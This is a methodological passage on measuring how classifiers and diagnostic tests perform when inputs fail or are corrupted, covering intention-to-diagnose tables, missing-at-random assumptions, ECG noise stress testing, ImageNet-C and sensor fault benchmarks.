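Maurino applied this method to 14 kinds of classifier that predict whether a visitor to an online shop will buy something. The dataset had 12,330 visits, and the metric was F1. The score changed by a statistically significant amount, averaging more than 5% of the baseline, in only 44 of 728 combinations of classifier, error type and corrupted columns. Corruption raised the score in 40 of these 44. In a second dataset, of 1,000 credit records, 77 of 980 combinations passed the same threshold, and the score rose in 86% of them.

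Maurino suggests that injected outliers may have made the rarer category easier to separate, but did not test this. Weak baselines probably explain part of the effect. Linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent account for 34 of the 44 cases in the shopping data. In one of them, outliers in a minor column raised F1 by an average of 87% of the baseline. Since F1 cannot exceed 100%, the uncorrupted model must have scored below 54% in at least some runs. Maurino left all the models at their default settings, so some of the apparent benefit of errors may come from how poorly the models performed without them.

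This method can help a developer decide which columns of the training data to clean, but it cannot show how a deployed classifier responds to a faulty reading, because the test data contain no faulty readings.

### The same cases, preprocessing and model

To measure the damage from an injected error, an evaluator needs a baseline that differs from the corrupted run only in that error. Both runs must therefore use the same cases, preprocessing and frozen model.

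If the baseline covers only complete recordings and the corrupted run covers all of them, the difference between the scores includes a selection effect. Preparing a baseline can also change the cases. Budach and colleagues removed existing duplicates from their datasets before adding new ones, which shrank a dataset of bank customers so much that they drew no conclusions from that experiment. Where they had to construct a clean baseline, they also reported the result for the original data, so readers can see the effect of the preparation.

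Using identical cases also removes differences due to chance. Maurino uses the same training and test split at every corruption level within a run, so no level gets an easier test set that could be mistaken for an effect of the errors. Fan and colleagues fix the random seeds that generate their failures, so every model receives the same corrupted windows.

Mismatched preprocessing can reverse a comparison between models. Nevin et al. (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, showed this with models that predict a number instead of a category. They cleaned Airbnb rental data in 98 ways, which differed in how they handled missing values, outliers and duplicates, and trained models to predict the price. In one comparison, a random forest always beat a gradient-boosted tree model when both were tested on the same cleaned data. But the gradient-boosted model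 did better on some test sets with the incomplete records removed than the random forest did on any test set with the missing values filled in, so an evaluator who compared those two scores would choose the weaker model.

Deleting incomplete records changed the set of cases as well as the preprocessing, since about a fifth of the Airbnb records had missing values. Its effect also varied between datasets. In a second dataset, of census records used to predict people's ages, random forests did far worse on the test sets without the incomplete records. Evaluators therefore have no standard correction for a mismatched baseline.

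The preprocessing settings must also stay fixed. Li and colleagues calculate the averages and limits for cleaning from the training data alone and apply them unchanged to the test data. Suppose an evaluator adds a constant error of 5 units to every reading from a sensor, then recalculates the sensor's average from the corrupted test data. Subtracting the new average removes the error, so a serious fault appears harmless. A deployed system with fixed settings would pass the error on to the classifier.

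Freezing the model means keeping its weights, settings and any threshold it uses to choose a category unchanged. Retraining can show whether training on faulty data helps, but a smartwatch keeps using the same model when its strap slips.

### Why a small loss is not enough

A robustness figure is hard to interpret without the baseline score. On PAMAP2, which has sensors at the wrist, chest and ankle, BRITS and SAITS both lost 0.3 points of macro-F1 when Fan and colleagues injected sensor failures. But BRITS started from 93.2% and SAITS from 89.8%, so BRITS was still more than three points better under those failures.

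Ranking models by how much their scores drop under failures can put a worse model first. On the same dataset, HARMamba's score rose slightly with the failures and MCSTN's fell by 0.6 points, but MCSTN still reached 94.2%, 2.7 points above HARMamba. In the extreme case, the score of the program that always outputs "walking" doesn't drop at all when the sensors fail, because the program never used them.

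## When may cases with operational failures be left out?

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether evaluators may leave out failed cases, as the score without operational failures does. When a scan is too blurred to give a result, researchers can often use a second, more reliable test to find out whether the patient has the disease. Most evaluators of field data, however, don't know the true state of their failed cases.

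### The 3×2 table

A test with two possible results normally produces a table with two rows (positive and negative) and two columns (disease present and absent). A 3×2 table adds a row for non-evaluable cases.

The counts below come from *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of telling cancer from benign masses in 300 patients with a mass in or near an ovary. Surgeons removed every mass, and tissue examination showed which were malignant. One of the methods was the Simple Rules, a checklist of five ultrasound features that suggest cancer and five that suggest a benign mass. The checklist gives no answer if a mass has features of both kinds or of neither.

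| Simple Rules result | Malignant (155) | Benign (145) |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 83 | 5 |
| Benign | 21 | 117 |
| No result | 51 | 23 |

An evaluator can exclude the 74 masses without a result, count them all as positive, count them all as negative, or count them all as wrong. The last rule, known as intention to diagnose, treats a missing result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. The name echoes "intention to treat", the rule that drug trials keep patients in the analysis even if they never took the drug. Soccio and colleagues published the first and last rows of the next table, and the other two follow from their counts.

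| Rule for the 74 masses | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 79.8% (83 of 104) | 95.9% (117 of 122) | 88.5% |
| Count as positive | 86.5% (134 of 155) | 80.7% (117 of 145) | 83.7% |
| Count as negative | 53.5% (83 of 155) | 96.6% (140 of 145) | 74.3% |
| Count as wrong (intention to diagnose) | 53.5% (83 of 155) | 80.7% (117 of 145) | 66.7% |

Intention-to-diagnose sensitivity is the share of malignant masses that got any result, multiplied by the sensitivity among those masses: 104/155 × 83/104, or 67.1% × 79.8% = 53.5%. Someone who sees only the 53.5% can't tell whether the checklist mistakes cancers for harmless growths or gives no answer. Mistaking a cancer for a harmless growth is more dangerous, because a doctor who gets no answer knows to look further.

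### The CT angiography studies

The main dispute over these rules concerns coronary CT angiography, a CT scan used to find narrowed arteries in the heart. Researchers check its results against conventional angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart and injects dye. Some CT scans are unreadable, especially where calcium has built up in the artery walls.

In *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) asked how much the handling of unreadable scans affects the published accuracy. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013), summarises the results. The 120 suitable studies the team found, with 10,287 patients, differed greatly in how they handled such scans. Only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to fill in a 3×2 table.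 Pooled over these 26, sensitivity was 98.2% with a conventional 2×2 table and 92.7% with intention to diagnose. The positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a positive result is in people with the disease than in people without it, fell from 9.1 to 4.4. Schuetz and colleagues concluded that intention to diagnose gives a more realistic picture of what the scan can do in a clinic.

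Ma and colleagues re-analysed the same 26 studies under all four rules. Their table also includes the predictive values, which doctors often find more useful than sensitivity and specificity. The positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who don't.

| Rule for unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
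|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 98.0% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 97.8% |
| Count as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | 78.9% | 97.8% |
| Count as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| Count as wrong | 91.7% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 90.9% |

Dividing the last row by the first gives a rough estimate of how often the scan was readable. About 6% of the people with narrowed arteries had no readable scan (91.7/98.0 = 0.936), compared with about 13% of the people without (76.2/87.4 = 0.872). The healthier group had more failures even though calcium deposits are more common in people with heart disease. A likely reason is that one clearly blocked artery is enough to call a patient positive, even if the rest of the scan is blurred, whereas calling a patient healthy requires a clear view of every artery.

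### Missing at random

Ma and colleagues disagree that leaving out failed scans necessarily makes the test look better than it is. Their argument relies on a classification of missing data that Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf apply to medical tests in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023).

A result is missing completely at random if the failure has nothing to do with the patient, as when someone contaminates a urine sample. It is missing at random if the failure depends on known facts, such as whether the patient has the disease, but is otherwise unrelated to the result the test would have given. It is missing not at random if the failure is still related to that result after accounting for the known facts. For example, small tumours might be both harder to detect and more likely to produce an unreadable image.

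Let T be 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one, including the result that a failed test would have given. Let D be the true state, and M be 1 if the test failed. If the true state is the only known fact that matters, missing at random means that

P(T = 1 | D, M = 1) = P(T = 1 | D, M = 0).

In other words, the test would have been correct as often in the failed cases as in the others, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it.

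Suppose that 2,500 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and that a test for it has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% when it works. The test fails for 10% of the patients with the disease and 20% of those without, and the failures are otherwise random within each group. These accuracy and failure rates come from one of Ma and colleagues' simulations.

| | If the test never failed | Failures excluded | Failures counted as wrong |
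|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% (1,750 of 2,500) | 70% (1,575 of 2,250) | 63% (1,575 of 2,500) |
| Specificity | 90% (6,750 of 7,500) | 90% (5,400 of 6,000) | 72% (5,400 of 7,500) |
| Positive predictive value | 70% (1,750 of 2,500) | 72.4% (1,575 of 2,175) | 42.9% (1,575 of 3,675) |
| Share of patients with the disease | 25% | 27.3% | 25% |

As in the earlier example of patients who cough during a lung scan, exclusion doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity, because each uses only one column of the 3×2 table. The positive predictive value uses both columns, and exclusion removes more patients without the disease than with it. The disease therefore looks more common than it is, and the predictive value rises from 70% to 72.4%.

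Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated meta-analyses, each of 30 studies, for this pair of failure rates. Exclusion estimated sensitivity and specificity to within about 0.1% of their true values. Intention to diagnose underestimated sensitivity by 12.3% and specificity by 22.3%, and its 95% confidence interval for specificity almost never included the true value. To correct the predictive values as well, they recommend a statistical model that estimates how common the disease is from all patients, including those whose test failed. The correction is small for the CT studies, where the model gives a positive predictive value of 87.8%, compared with 88.4% under exclusion.

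Whether 72.4% is an error in the example depends on who is using the figure. For a doctor with a positive result, it is correct, because the patient's test worked and 72.4% of patients with a positive result have the disease. The 70% figure describes a test that never fails, but the doctor's test can fail. The 42.9% figure is no use to the doctor because its false positives include 1,500 people who never received a positive result.

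### Are the failures really random?

The simulations cannot show that exclusion is safe for CT angiography, because Ma and colleagues assumed in all three scenarios that results were missing at random. If that assumption is false, exclusion produces a selection effect even among cases with the same true state. If the test in the example would have detected only half of the failed cases with the disease, its sensitivity without failures would be 68% instead of 70%, and exclusion would overstate it by 10% × (70 − 50) = 2 points.

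Stahlmann and colleagues point out that nobody can determine the mechanism from the data alone. An evaluator can and should check whether failures are associated with age, weight or the scanner used. But the evaluator can't check whether failures are associated with the results the failed tests would have given, because those results don't exist, so the judgement depends on knowing why tests fail.

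There is good reason to doubt the assumption for CT angiography. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, identify calcified vessels as a particular source of unreadable stretches of artery. A patient with slightly less calcium may have a scan that is readable but easy to misread, so failures and mistakes tend to occur in similar patients. If one obvious blockage is enough for a positive result, nearly all the patients whose disease is easy to detect will also remain after exclusion. Both effects make the results after exclusion too favourable, so Schuetz and colleagues are probably right about the direction of the error.

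According to the limits set by the "count as negative" and "count as positive" rules, if every image had been readable, the scan's pooled sensitivity would have been between 91.7% and 98.1% and its specificity between 75.9% and 89.0%. Intention to diagnose gives values at or near the bottom of both ranges because it assumes that the scan would have been wrong about every patient whose image failed, which is implausible for a test that is right about the great majority of the others. Exclusion gives values near the top of both ranges, which are correct only if the failed cases were no harder than the rest. The true values are probably between the two and closer to exclusion, but the 26 studies do not show exactly where.

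### The test when it works, or the whole service

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups ask different questions. Ma and colleagues estimate how accurate the scan would be if it worked for everyone, which is what a manufacturer needs to know when comparing two ways of reading images. Schuetz and colleagues want to know what a clinic gains by sending a patient for a scan, including the chance that the patient comes back without an answer. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scanner needs this second kind of figure.

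For the hospital, however, counting every failure as wrong is not quite right. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, argue that no single rule is best and that the analysis should match how doctors will use the test. If a clinic sends everyone with an unreadable CT scan for conventional angiography, it treats the failed scan as a positive. The CT step then has a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 75.9%. It misses few people with narrowed arteries but sends many healthy people for an invasive procedure.

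Intention to diagnose is better understood as a worst case than as a description of clinical practice. No clinic could follow it, because staff would have to send home the patients with unreadable scans who have the disease and refer those who don't, without knowing which are which. Pavlou and colleagues recommend the rule as a worst case, to guard against overestimating a test. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a meta-analysis that helps define which patients with chest pain should have the scan, also uses it explicitly as one.

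Shinkins and colleagues illustrate the difference with a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, for detecting bladder cancer. In 111 patients (about 15%), the scan worked but showed neither a clear tumour nor a clearly healthy bladder. Leaving them out gives a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 99%. But these patients would still need a doctor to examine the bladder with a rigid viewing tube, just like patients with a positive scan. Counting them as positive barely changes the sensitivity, at 95%, but lowers the specificity to 83% and the positive predictive value to 58%, which means that only 58% of the patients sent for the examination have cancer.

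The same study had five technical failures among 747 scans, and Shinkins and colleagues accept excluding them. The study's researchers found no connection between these failures and cancer, and they reported the number of failures and their causes. The failures were also so rare that counting all five as wrong would lower the accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points.

Shinkins and colleagues call a technical failure an invalid result, and a technically sound but unclear result a valid inconclusive result. Repeating the test may resolve an invalid result, but a valid inconclusive result will probably recur. A lost radio message from a wearable sensor is an invalid result. If a neighbour's equipment caused the loss, an evaluator who wants to know how good the classifier is may reasonably leave that window out. When a classifier receives intact data and cannot decide, the result is valid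 but inconclusive, and leaving out such windows removes the ones that are hardest to classify. It also makes little sense to call these results "missing". A blurred scan could have been sharp, but the Simple Rules checklist had complete information about each of the 74 masses and still gave no answer.

Excluding operational failures also hides improvements that make a test work more often. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, phase II dose-finding study* tested landiolol, a drug that slows the heart, in patients having coronary CT angiography. The table compares the placebo group with the higher-dose group.

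| | Placebo | Landiolol, 0.125 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a readable scan | 58.6% (34 of 58) | 77.4% (41 of 53) |
| Sensitivity, readable scans only | 92.3% (12 of 13) | 93.8% (15 of 16) |
| Specificity, readable scans only | 81.0% (17 of 21) | 96.0% (24 of 25) |
| All patients correctly classified | 50.0% (29 of 58) | 73.6% (39 of 53) |

The drug barely changed sensitivity among readable scans. Specificity was higher, but with 21 and 25 patients the difference could easily be chance. Yet the share of all patients classified correctly rose by 23.6 points, mostly because more scans were readable. If accuracy among readable scans had stayed at the placebo group's 85.3%, the drug would still have raised that share to 66.0%. Similarly, a better battery in a wearable sensor could greatly benefit the user without changing a score that leaves out operational failures.

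### Eight systems for diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. England invites people with diabetes to regular screening, where up to three trained people grade photographs of their retinas. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested whether software could sort the photographs first, so that people would grade only those it flags. They ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits by 126,365 people in north-east London. The ground truth was the final human grade for the worse eye, and 24,479 visits showed disease serious enough to refer.

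The study's *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025) distinguishes technical software failures, such as corrupted files or too little memory, from photographs that the software can open but not grade, for instance because of a dense cataract. A visit counts as a failure if one of the necessary photographs is unusable and no good photograph of the same part of the same eye exists. Rudnicka and colleagues counted all software failures as positive, because a person would then have to look at the photographs. This suits the intended use, but a system gets credit for flagging a patient with serious disease even if it did so only because the file was corrupted. Failures on healthy eyes count as false alarms.

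The human graders could not grade the photographs from 5,622 visits (2.8%). The test may have given an ordinary result at these visits, but the true state is unknown, so they need an extra column in the table instead of an extra row. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated sensitivity both without these visits and with them added to the group that the software should flag. The fourth column below is an estimate based on the other published figures.

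| System | Sensitivity, referable disease only | Sensitivity, ungradable visits added | Ungradable visits flagged (approx.) | Other visits flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 98.7% | 95.9% | 84% | 69.5% |
| B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96% | 39.8% |
| C | 95.8% | 92.3% | 77% | 60.1% |
| F | 89.8% | 83.5% | 56% | 25.5% |
| A | 87.2% | 83.0% | 65% | 44.0% |
| G | 87.0% | 80.3% | 51% | 19.1% |
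| D | 84.2% | 75.2% | 36% | 13.5% |
| H | 83.7% | 78.5% | 56% | 24.6% |

When the ungradable visits are added, system B overtakes E at the top, and D falls from seventh place to last. The English programme expects its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% for referable disease. Six of the systems pass that mark without the ungradable visits, but only three do with them. The standard wasn't written for sensitivity that includes ungradable visits, so F, A and G wouldn't necessarily fail it officially. Still, a purchasing decision could depend heavily on a group that makes up less than 3% of visits, because sensitivity leaves out the large healthy majority. Once added, the ungradable visits are almost a fifth of the cases that a system should flag.

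Which column is better again depends on the question. The first measures how well the software recognises disease that a person can see, while the second measures how well it picks out everyone who needs further attention. In the English programme, a specialist grader reviews patients with ungradable photographs to decide whether they should go to a hospital eye clinic. Software that marks such a patient as free of disease could prevent that review, and System D did this at about 3,600 visits. Some of those eyes may have been healthy, but there was no good reason to conclude that from the photographs. The second column is therefore more relevant to a screening service, although "sensitivity" is a slightly misleading name for it.

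Leaving out ungradable visits raises measured sensitivity most in the groups where failures are most common. The graders found the photographs ungradable at 1.0% of visits by people under 30 and 6.8% of visits by people aged 75 or over, who more often have cataracts or small pupils. Including these visits lowers system D's sensitivity from 90.2% to 87.4% in the younger group and from 76.2% to 59.1% in the older group. System D also recognises disease less often in older people when the photographs are gradable. Because the ungradable visits are mostly by older people, leaving them out would make the system's overall sensitivity too high even if failures were random at any given age. An evaluator can correct for this by calculating the score for each age group and weighting the groups by their real sizes. For sensitivity, the evaluator would also have to estimate how many of the ungradable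 eyes in each group had referable disease.

The result also depends on what other checks the service uses. Rudnicka and colleagues repeated the analysis with an extra rule that flags anyone whose vision in an eye test is 6/12 or worse, meaning they can read at 6 metres only what a person with normal sight can read at 12. Many people with cloudy eyes fail this test. With the extra rule, system D's sensitivity including ungradable visits rose from 75.2% to 86.5%, and all eight systems were above 85%. But the share of all visits that D sent to human graders also rose, from 22.8% to 35.1%.

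### Inconclusive answers from ChatGPT

Soccio and colleagues, whose counts for the Simple Rules appear above, mainly studied ChatGPT. They gave its GPT-5 version a written description of each of the 300 masses and asked whether the mass was more likely benign or malignant. Prompt A gave the mass's structure, its size and a score for its blood flow. Prompt B added the blood level of CA125, a protein that is often raised in ovarian cancer. The researchers marked an answer as inconclusive if it did not clearly choose one of the two categories. There were 27 inconclusive answers with prompt A (14 malignant and 13 benign masses) and 13 with prompt B (6 malignant and 7 benign).

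Soccio and colleagues counted these answers as wrong in their main analysis, because a doctor who asks for a classification and doesn't get one has gained nothing. They then repeated the analysis with these answers excluded. The resulting accuracies can be calculated from their counts.

| Method | Masses without an answer | Sensitivity / specificity / accuracy, counted as wrong | Sensitivity / specificity / accuracy, excluded |
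|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompt A | 27 | 72.3% / 74.5% / 73.3% | 79.4% / 81.8% / 80.6% |
| ChatGPT, prompt B | 13 | 73.5% / 75.9% / 74.7% | 76.5% / 79.7% / 78.0% |
| Simple Rules | 74 | 53.5% / 80.7% / 66.7% | 79.8% / 95.9% / 88.5% |
| Expert's judgement | 0 | 93.5% / 80.7% / 87.3% | unchanged |

Prompt B does better on all three measures if inconclusive answers count as wrong, but prompt A does better on all three if the evaluator leaves them out. The differences are small and their confidence intervals overlap widely, so neither ranking is reliable. Still, anyone choosing a prompt from these numbers would have their choice decided by a scoring rule that is unrelated to ovarian masses.

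The accuracy of the Simple Rules checklist changes even more. It is the lowest in the table when the 74 masses that the checklist could not classify are included, and the highest when they are left out. In the second case it narrowly beats an ultrasound expert with at least 15 years of experience, but the comparison is unfair because the expert had to judge all 300 masses. The 74 were probably harder than average, since many of them would have had both benign and malignant features. A fair test would compare the checklist and the expert on the same masses, the 226 that the checklist did classify. Likewise, to compare the two prompts when they work, an evaluator should use only the masses for which both gave an answer, of which there must be at least 260.

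The Simple Rules also gave no result more often for malignant masses (33%) than for benign ones (16%). The missing-at-random assumption allows such a difference, so the difference doesn't prove that exclusion biases sensitivity. But a hospital relying on the checklist would be left without an answer more often when the patient had cancer.

Soccio and colleagues collected 339 ultrasound examinations but excluded 39 from even the strict analysis because the CA125 measurement was missing. Prompt A doesn't use CA125, so ChatGPT could have classified these masses as well. Missing blood tests are ordinary in hospitals, and an evaluator would want to measure their effect on prompt B. Prompt B's 74.7% accuracy counts every unclear answer as an error, but it covers only patients with complete records.

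## How are input errors injected, and how is the loss scored?

When a scan is unreadable, nobody can find out what a readable scan of the same patient would have shown. Injection avoids this problem because the evaluator damages a copy of an intact input and can observe both Y(0) and Y(1). But the evaluator has to choose the damage, so the score after injection depends on that choice as well as on the classifier.

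### Noise added to clean heart recordings

In 1984, Moody, Muldrow and Mark published a noise stress test for arrhythmia detectors, programs that find and classify heartbeats in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Noise stress testing*, a guide from the online medical recordings archive PhysioNet, explains that the effects of noise are hard to measure on ordinary recordings. Leaving out the noisy stretches can also bias a test. Physical activity causes noise but can also bring on a temporary shortage of blood to the heart, so leaving out those stretches would remove some of the episodes that a detector of such shortages should find.

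The test avoids this problem by recording the noise and the heartbeats separately. According to PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, physically active volunteers wore standard electrodes on their limbs, in positions where their heartbeats did not show up. This produced half an hour each of three kinds of noise: slow wandering of the baseline, muscle activity and electrode movement. Electrode movement is generally the most troublesome, because it can look like an abnormal heartbeat and simple filters can't remove it.

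A script then adds electrode noise to two clean recordings at six signal-to-noise ratios, from 24 down to −6 decibels. This ratio is usually calculated as 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power), so the signal has about 250 times the power of the noise at 24 decibels, the same power at 0, and about a quarter of the power at −6. The labels are copied from the clean recordings, so the correct answer is available even where a cardiologist could no longer read the trace.

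The first five minutes of each half-hour recording are clean, then two noisy minutes alternate with two clean ones, so about 13 of the 30 minutes are noisy. If a detector's success rate fell from 99% to 79% in the noisy minutes, its score for the whole recording would still be about 90%, assuming an even heart rate, so an evaluator should score the noisy stretches separately.

Researchers still use these noise recordings. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) adds random excerpts of all three kinds to the heartbeats it tests on, at 15 to 0 decibels. Like the original test, *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026), a study of software that restores noisy ECGs, uses them because naturally noisy recordings from daily life usually have no clean version.

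### The procedure

The same approach works for most classifiers and most faults:

1. Freeze the model, including its preprocessing settings and decision threshold.
2. Fix the test cases and their true labels, and save the output for each intact case.
3. Write the fault model, which states the type of error, the affected channels, how often errors occur, how long they last and how strong they are.
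4. Draw the severity and location of each error at random, and record the seed, the starting number that makes a random number generator repeat the same sequence.
5. Corrupt the input at the point in the chain where the fault would arise.
6. Rerun everything after that point.
7. Compare the two outputs for each case with the true label.

Evaluators who freeze the model can easily forget to freeze its confidence threshold too. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) applied 17 kinds of damage to photographs and tested a program that marks the people in them. The threshold that gave the best F1 score was about 0.27 for nearly undamaged images but about 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones. The average F1 over all conditions was 64.1% with a single threshold chosen on undamaged images and 66.2% with the best threshold for each condition.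 An evaluator who retunes the threshold after injecting the damage would therefore report the higher figure, although a deployed program with a fixed threshold would achieve only the lower one.

A fault model has to be precise enough for someone else to produce the same corrupted inputs. For the stair-approach classifier, it might be: "In each recording, choose one sensor node uniformly at random. Add a constant error to its forward acceleration for the whole recording, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 standard deviations of the training data. Use seed 17." An evaluator can also fix the conditions in advance instead of drawing them at random. *TrustFlow-ECG* uses a fixed list of 4,000 test windows, with 20 for each combination of eight recordings, five kinds of noise and five noise strengths.

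Where an error is injected matters because each later step can remove, spread or amplify it. The stair-approach system cuts its data into windows that overlap by 75%, so each reading appears in about four of them. If the evaluator drew a new error for every window, the same reading would have four different values, which no sensor could produce. The evaluator should therefore inject errors into the continuous recording, before the software aligns the streams and cuts the windows. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be to inject errors into a software tool's reply.

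Injecting errors later in the chain can still help show which part fails. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) is a heartbeat classifier that relies on the position of the tall peak in each beat. To separate the effect of a noisy waveform from that of misplaced peaks, its developers added noise to 400 ten-second segments, containing 5,374 beats, but supplied the peak positions from the clean signal. They tested misplaced peaks in another experiment. In a real monitor, the same noise would both distort the waveform and make the peaks harder to find. Neither test therefore gives the success rate of the whole system in noise, and the combined loss may not equal the sum of the two separate losses.

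Before trusting the result, the evaluator should run the procedure at severity zero. If the outputs differ from those for the intact inputs, something other than the fault has changed.

Comparing the outputs case by case gives more information than subtracting one success rate from another. Suppose a classifier labels 935 of 1,000 windows correctly before injection and 875 after it. The fault may have turned 60 correct outputs into errors, or it may have turned 90 correct outputs into errors and corrected 30 others. The success rate falls by six points either way, but in the second situation the classifier's output depends much more on the affected sensor.

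### Four ways to state the loss

Suppose that model A's error rate rises from 2% to 8% under a fault, and model B's rises from 10% to 12%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the fault | 98% | 90% |
| Success rate under the fault | 92% | 88% |
| Drop | 6 points | 2 points |
| Degradation ratio | 8/2 = 4 | 12/10 = 1.2 |

A is right more often than B under the fault, although its accuracy drops three times as much and its degradation ratio (the error rate under the fault divided by the error rate before it) is much higher. A is the better model to deploy however often the fault occurs. If the fault affects a random share p of cases, A's error rate is 2 + 6p per cent and B's is 10 + 2p per cent, so A's is lower for every p from 0 to 1.

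The choice can depend on p if the fault is more severe. If the fault raised A's error to 20% and B's to 14%, the two models would have the same error rate when 2 + 18p = 10 + 4p, or p = 0.57. A would still be the better choice unless the fault affected more than 57% of cases.

The drop is useful for deciding whether to repair a fault. Preventing the fault would prevent six errors per hundred affected cases for A's users, but only two for B's. The ratio shows how much the fault multiplies a model's clean error rate. It is easy to misread because it also rises when the clean score improves. If A's developers reduced its clean error from 2% to 1% and its error under the fault stayed at 8%, the ratio would double from 4 to 8, although no user would be worse off.

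The fourth measure, the worst case, is the result for the most damaging fault tested. An evaluator can report it as a success rate, a drop or a ratio, and the ranking of the models may again depend on that choice.

Published results sometimes don't make clear whether a drop is in percentage points or is a percentage of the original score. *HeartBeatAI* (2026) tests an ECG classifier with one to three leads missing, where leads are the separate views of the heart that an ECG records. With three leads missing, the classifier's macro-F1 fell by 14%, while a baseline model's fell by more than 35%. If a model started at 80%, a fall of 35% could mean 35 points, which leaves 45%, or 35% of the original score, which leaves 52%. Reporting the scores before and after injection would avoid this ambiguity.

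### Fog, blur and noise in photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known injection test for image classifiers, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and low contrast, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of the same test set. The files are lightly compressed, so an image with added camera noise also has slight compression damage.

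Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. To make them comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, then

Corruption error = (sum of the model's E(s, c) over five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's E(s, c) over five severities).

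The average of this value over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second measure subtracts each model's clean error first:

Relative corruption error = (sum of the model's E(s, c) − clean error over five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

Here the clean error is subtracted at every severity, and the average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. Lower scores are better on both measures. If B is the reference and there is only one severity, model A in the earlier example has a corruption error of 8/12, or 67%, but a relative corruption error of 6/2, or 300%.

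| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors on damaged images than AlexNet, but its error rate rises slightly more. If AlexNet has an average error rate of 80% under some corruption and ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 76.7%, ResNet-50 gets about 61% of the damaged images wrong. Its error rate has risen by about 37.5 percentage points, compared with 36.5 for AlexNet.

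Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better overall accuracy, and that robustness had hardly changed. Their results support this if robustness means a small rise in the error rate, but that definition favours weak models. AlexNet already gets 43.5% of the clean images wrong, so its error rate can rise by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1.

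The table also shows that clean error alone is not enough to choose a model, since DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but does better on both measures of corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because this would make a model look more robust than it is. They provide four other corruptions for development. They also measure stability, meaning how often the output changes between nearly identical images. When an image gradually changed in size, a ResNet-18 model changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. This measure is convenient for field data because it doesn't require labels, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would get a perfect score.

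Researchers have tried to make the damage more realistic in later test sets. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes ImageNet-3DCC, which uses a scene's three-dimensional geometry to add effects such as fog and blur.

### SensorFault-Bench

SensorFault-Bench (Windmann et al., 2026) is the most thorough recent procedure for sensor data. It tests forecasting models, which predict future numbers, rather than classifiers. The four tasks are to predict air pollution in Beijing, the power output of a wind turbine, the readings of an electricity transformer and the occupancy of freeway lanes near San Francisco. Each model receives the previous 96 hours of data and predicts the next 6 or 96 hours.

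The benchmark injects eight faults, one at a time. In the table, one unit is the standard deviation of that channel's training data.

| Fault | Effect on the input | At full severity |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Adds a constant to the whole window | 0.75 units |
| Attenuation | Shrinks deviations from the channel's training average | To 25% of their size |
| Noise | Adds random scatter to the whole window | Standard deviation of 1 unit |
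| Spike | Adds a jump to one reading per affected channel | 7.5 units |
| TimeStretch | Slows down half of the window | 5 times slower |
| TimeCompress | Speeds up half of the window | 10 times faster |
| StuckSensor | Repeats the last reading | For 95 of the 96 hours |
| MissingData | Creates a gap in all channels and fills it with the last readings | For 48 of the 96 hours |

"Drift" here is a constant offset, not an error that grows over time, although a very slow drift would look nearly constant over 96 hours. TimeStretch at half speed turns readings of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 into 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. If TimeCompress runs out of data before it reaches the end, it repeats the final reading. MissingData does not mark gaps for the model, so the benchmark does not measure how well a model would do with an availability mask.

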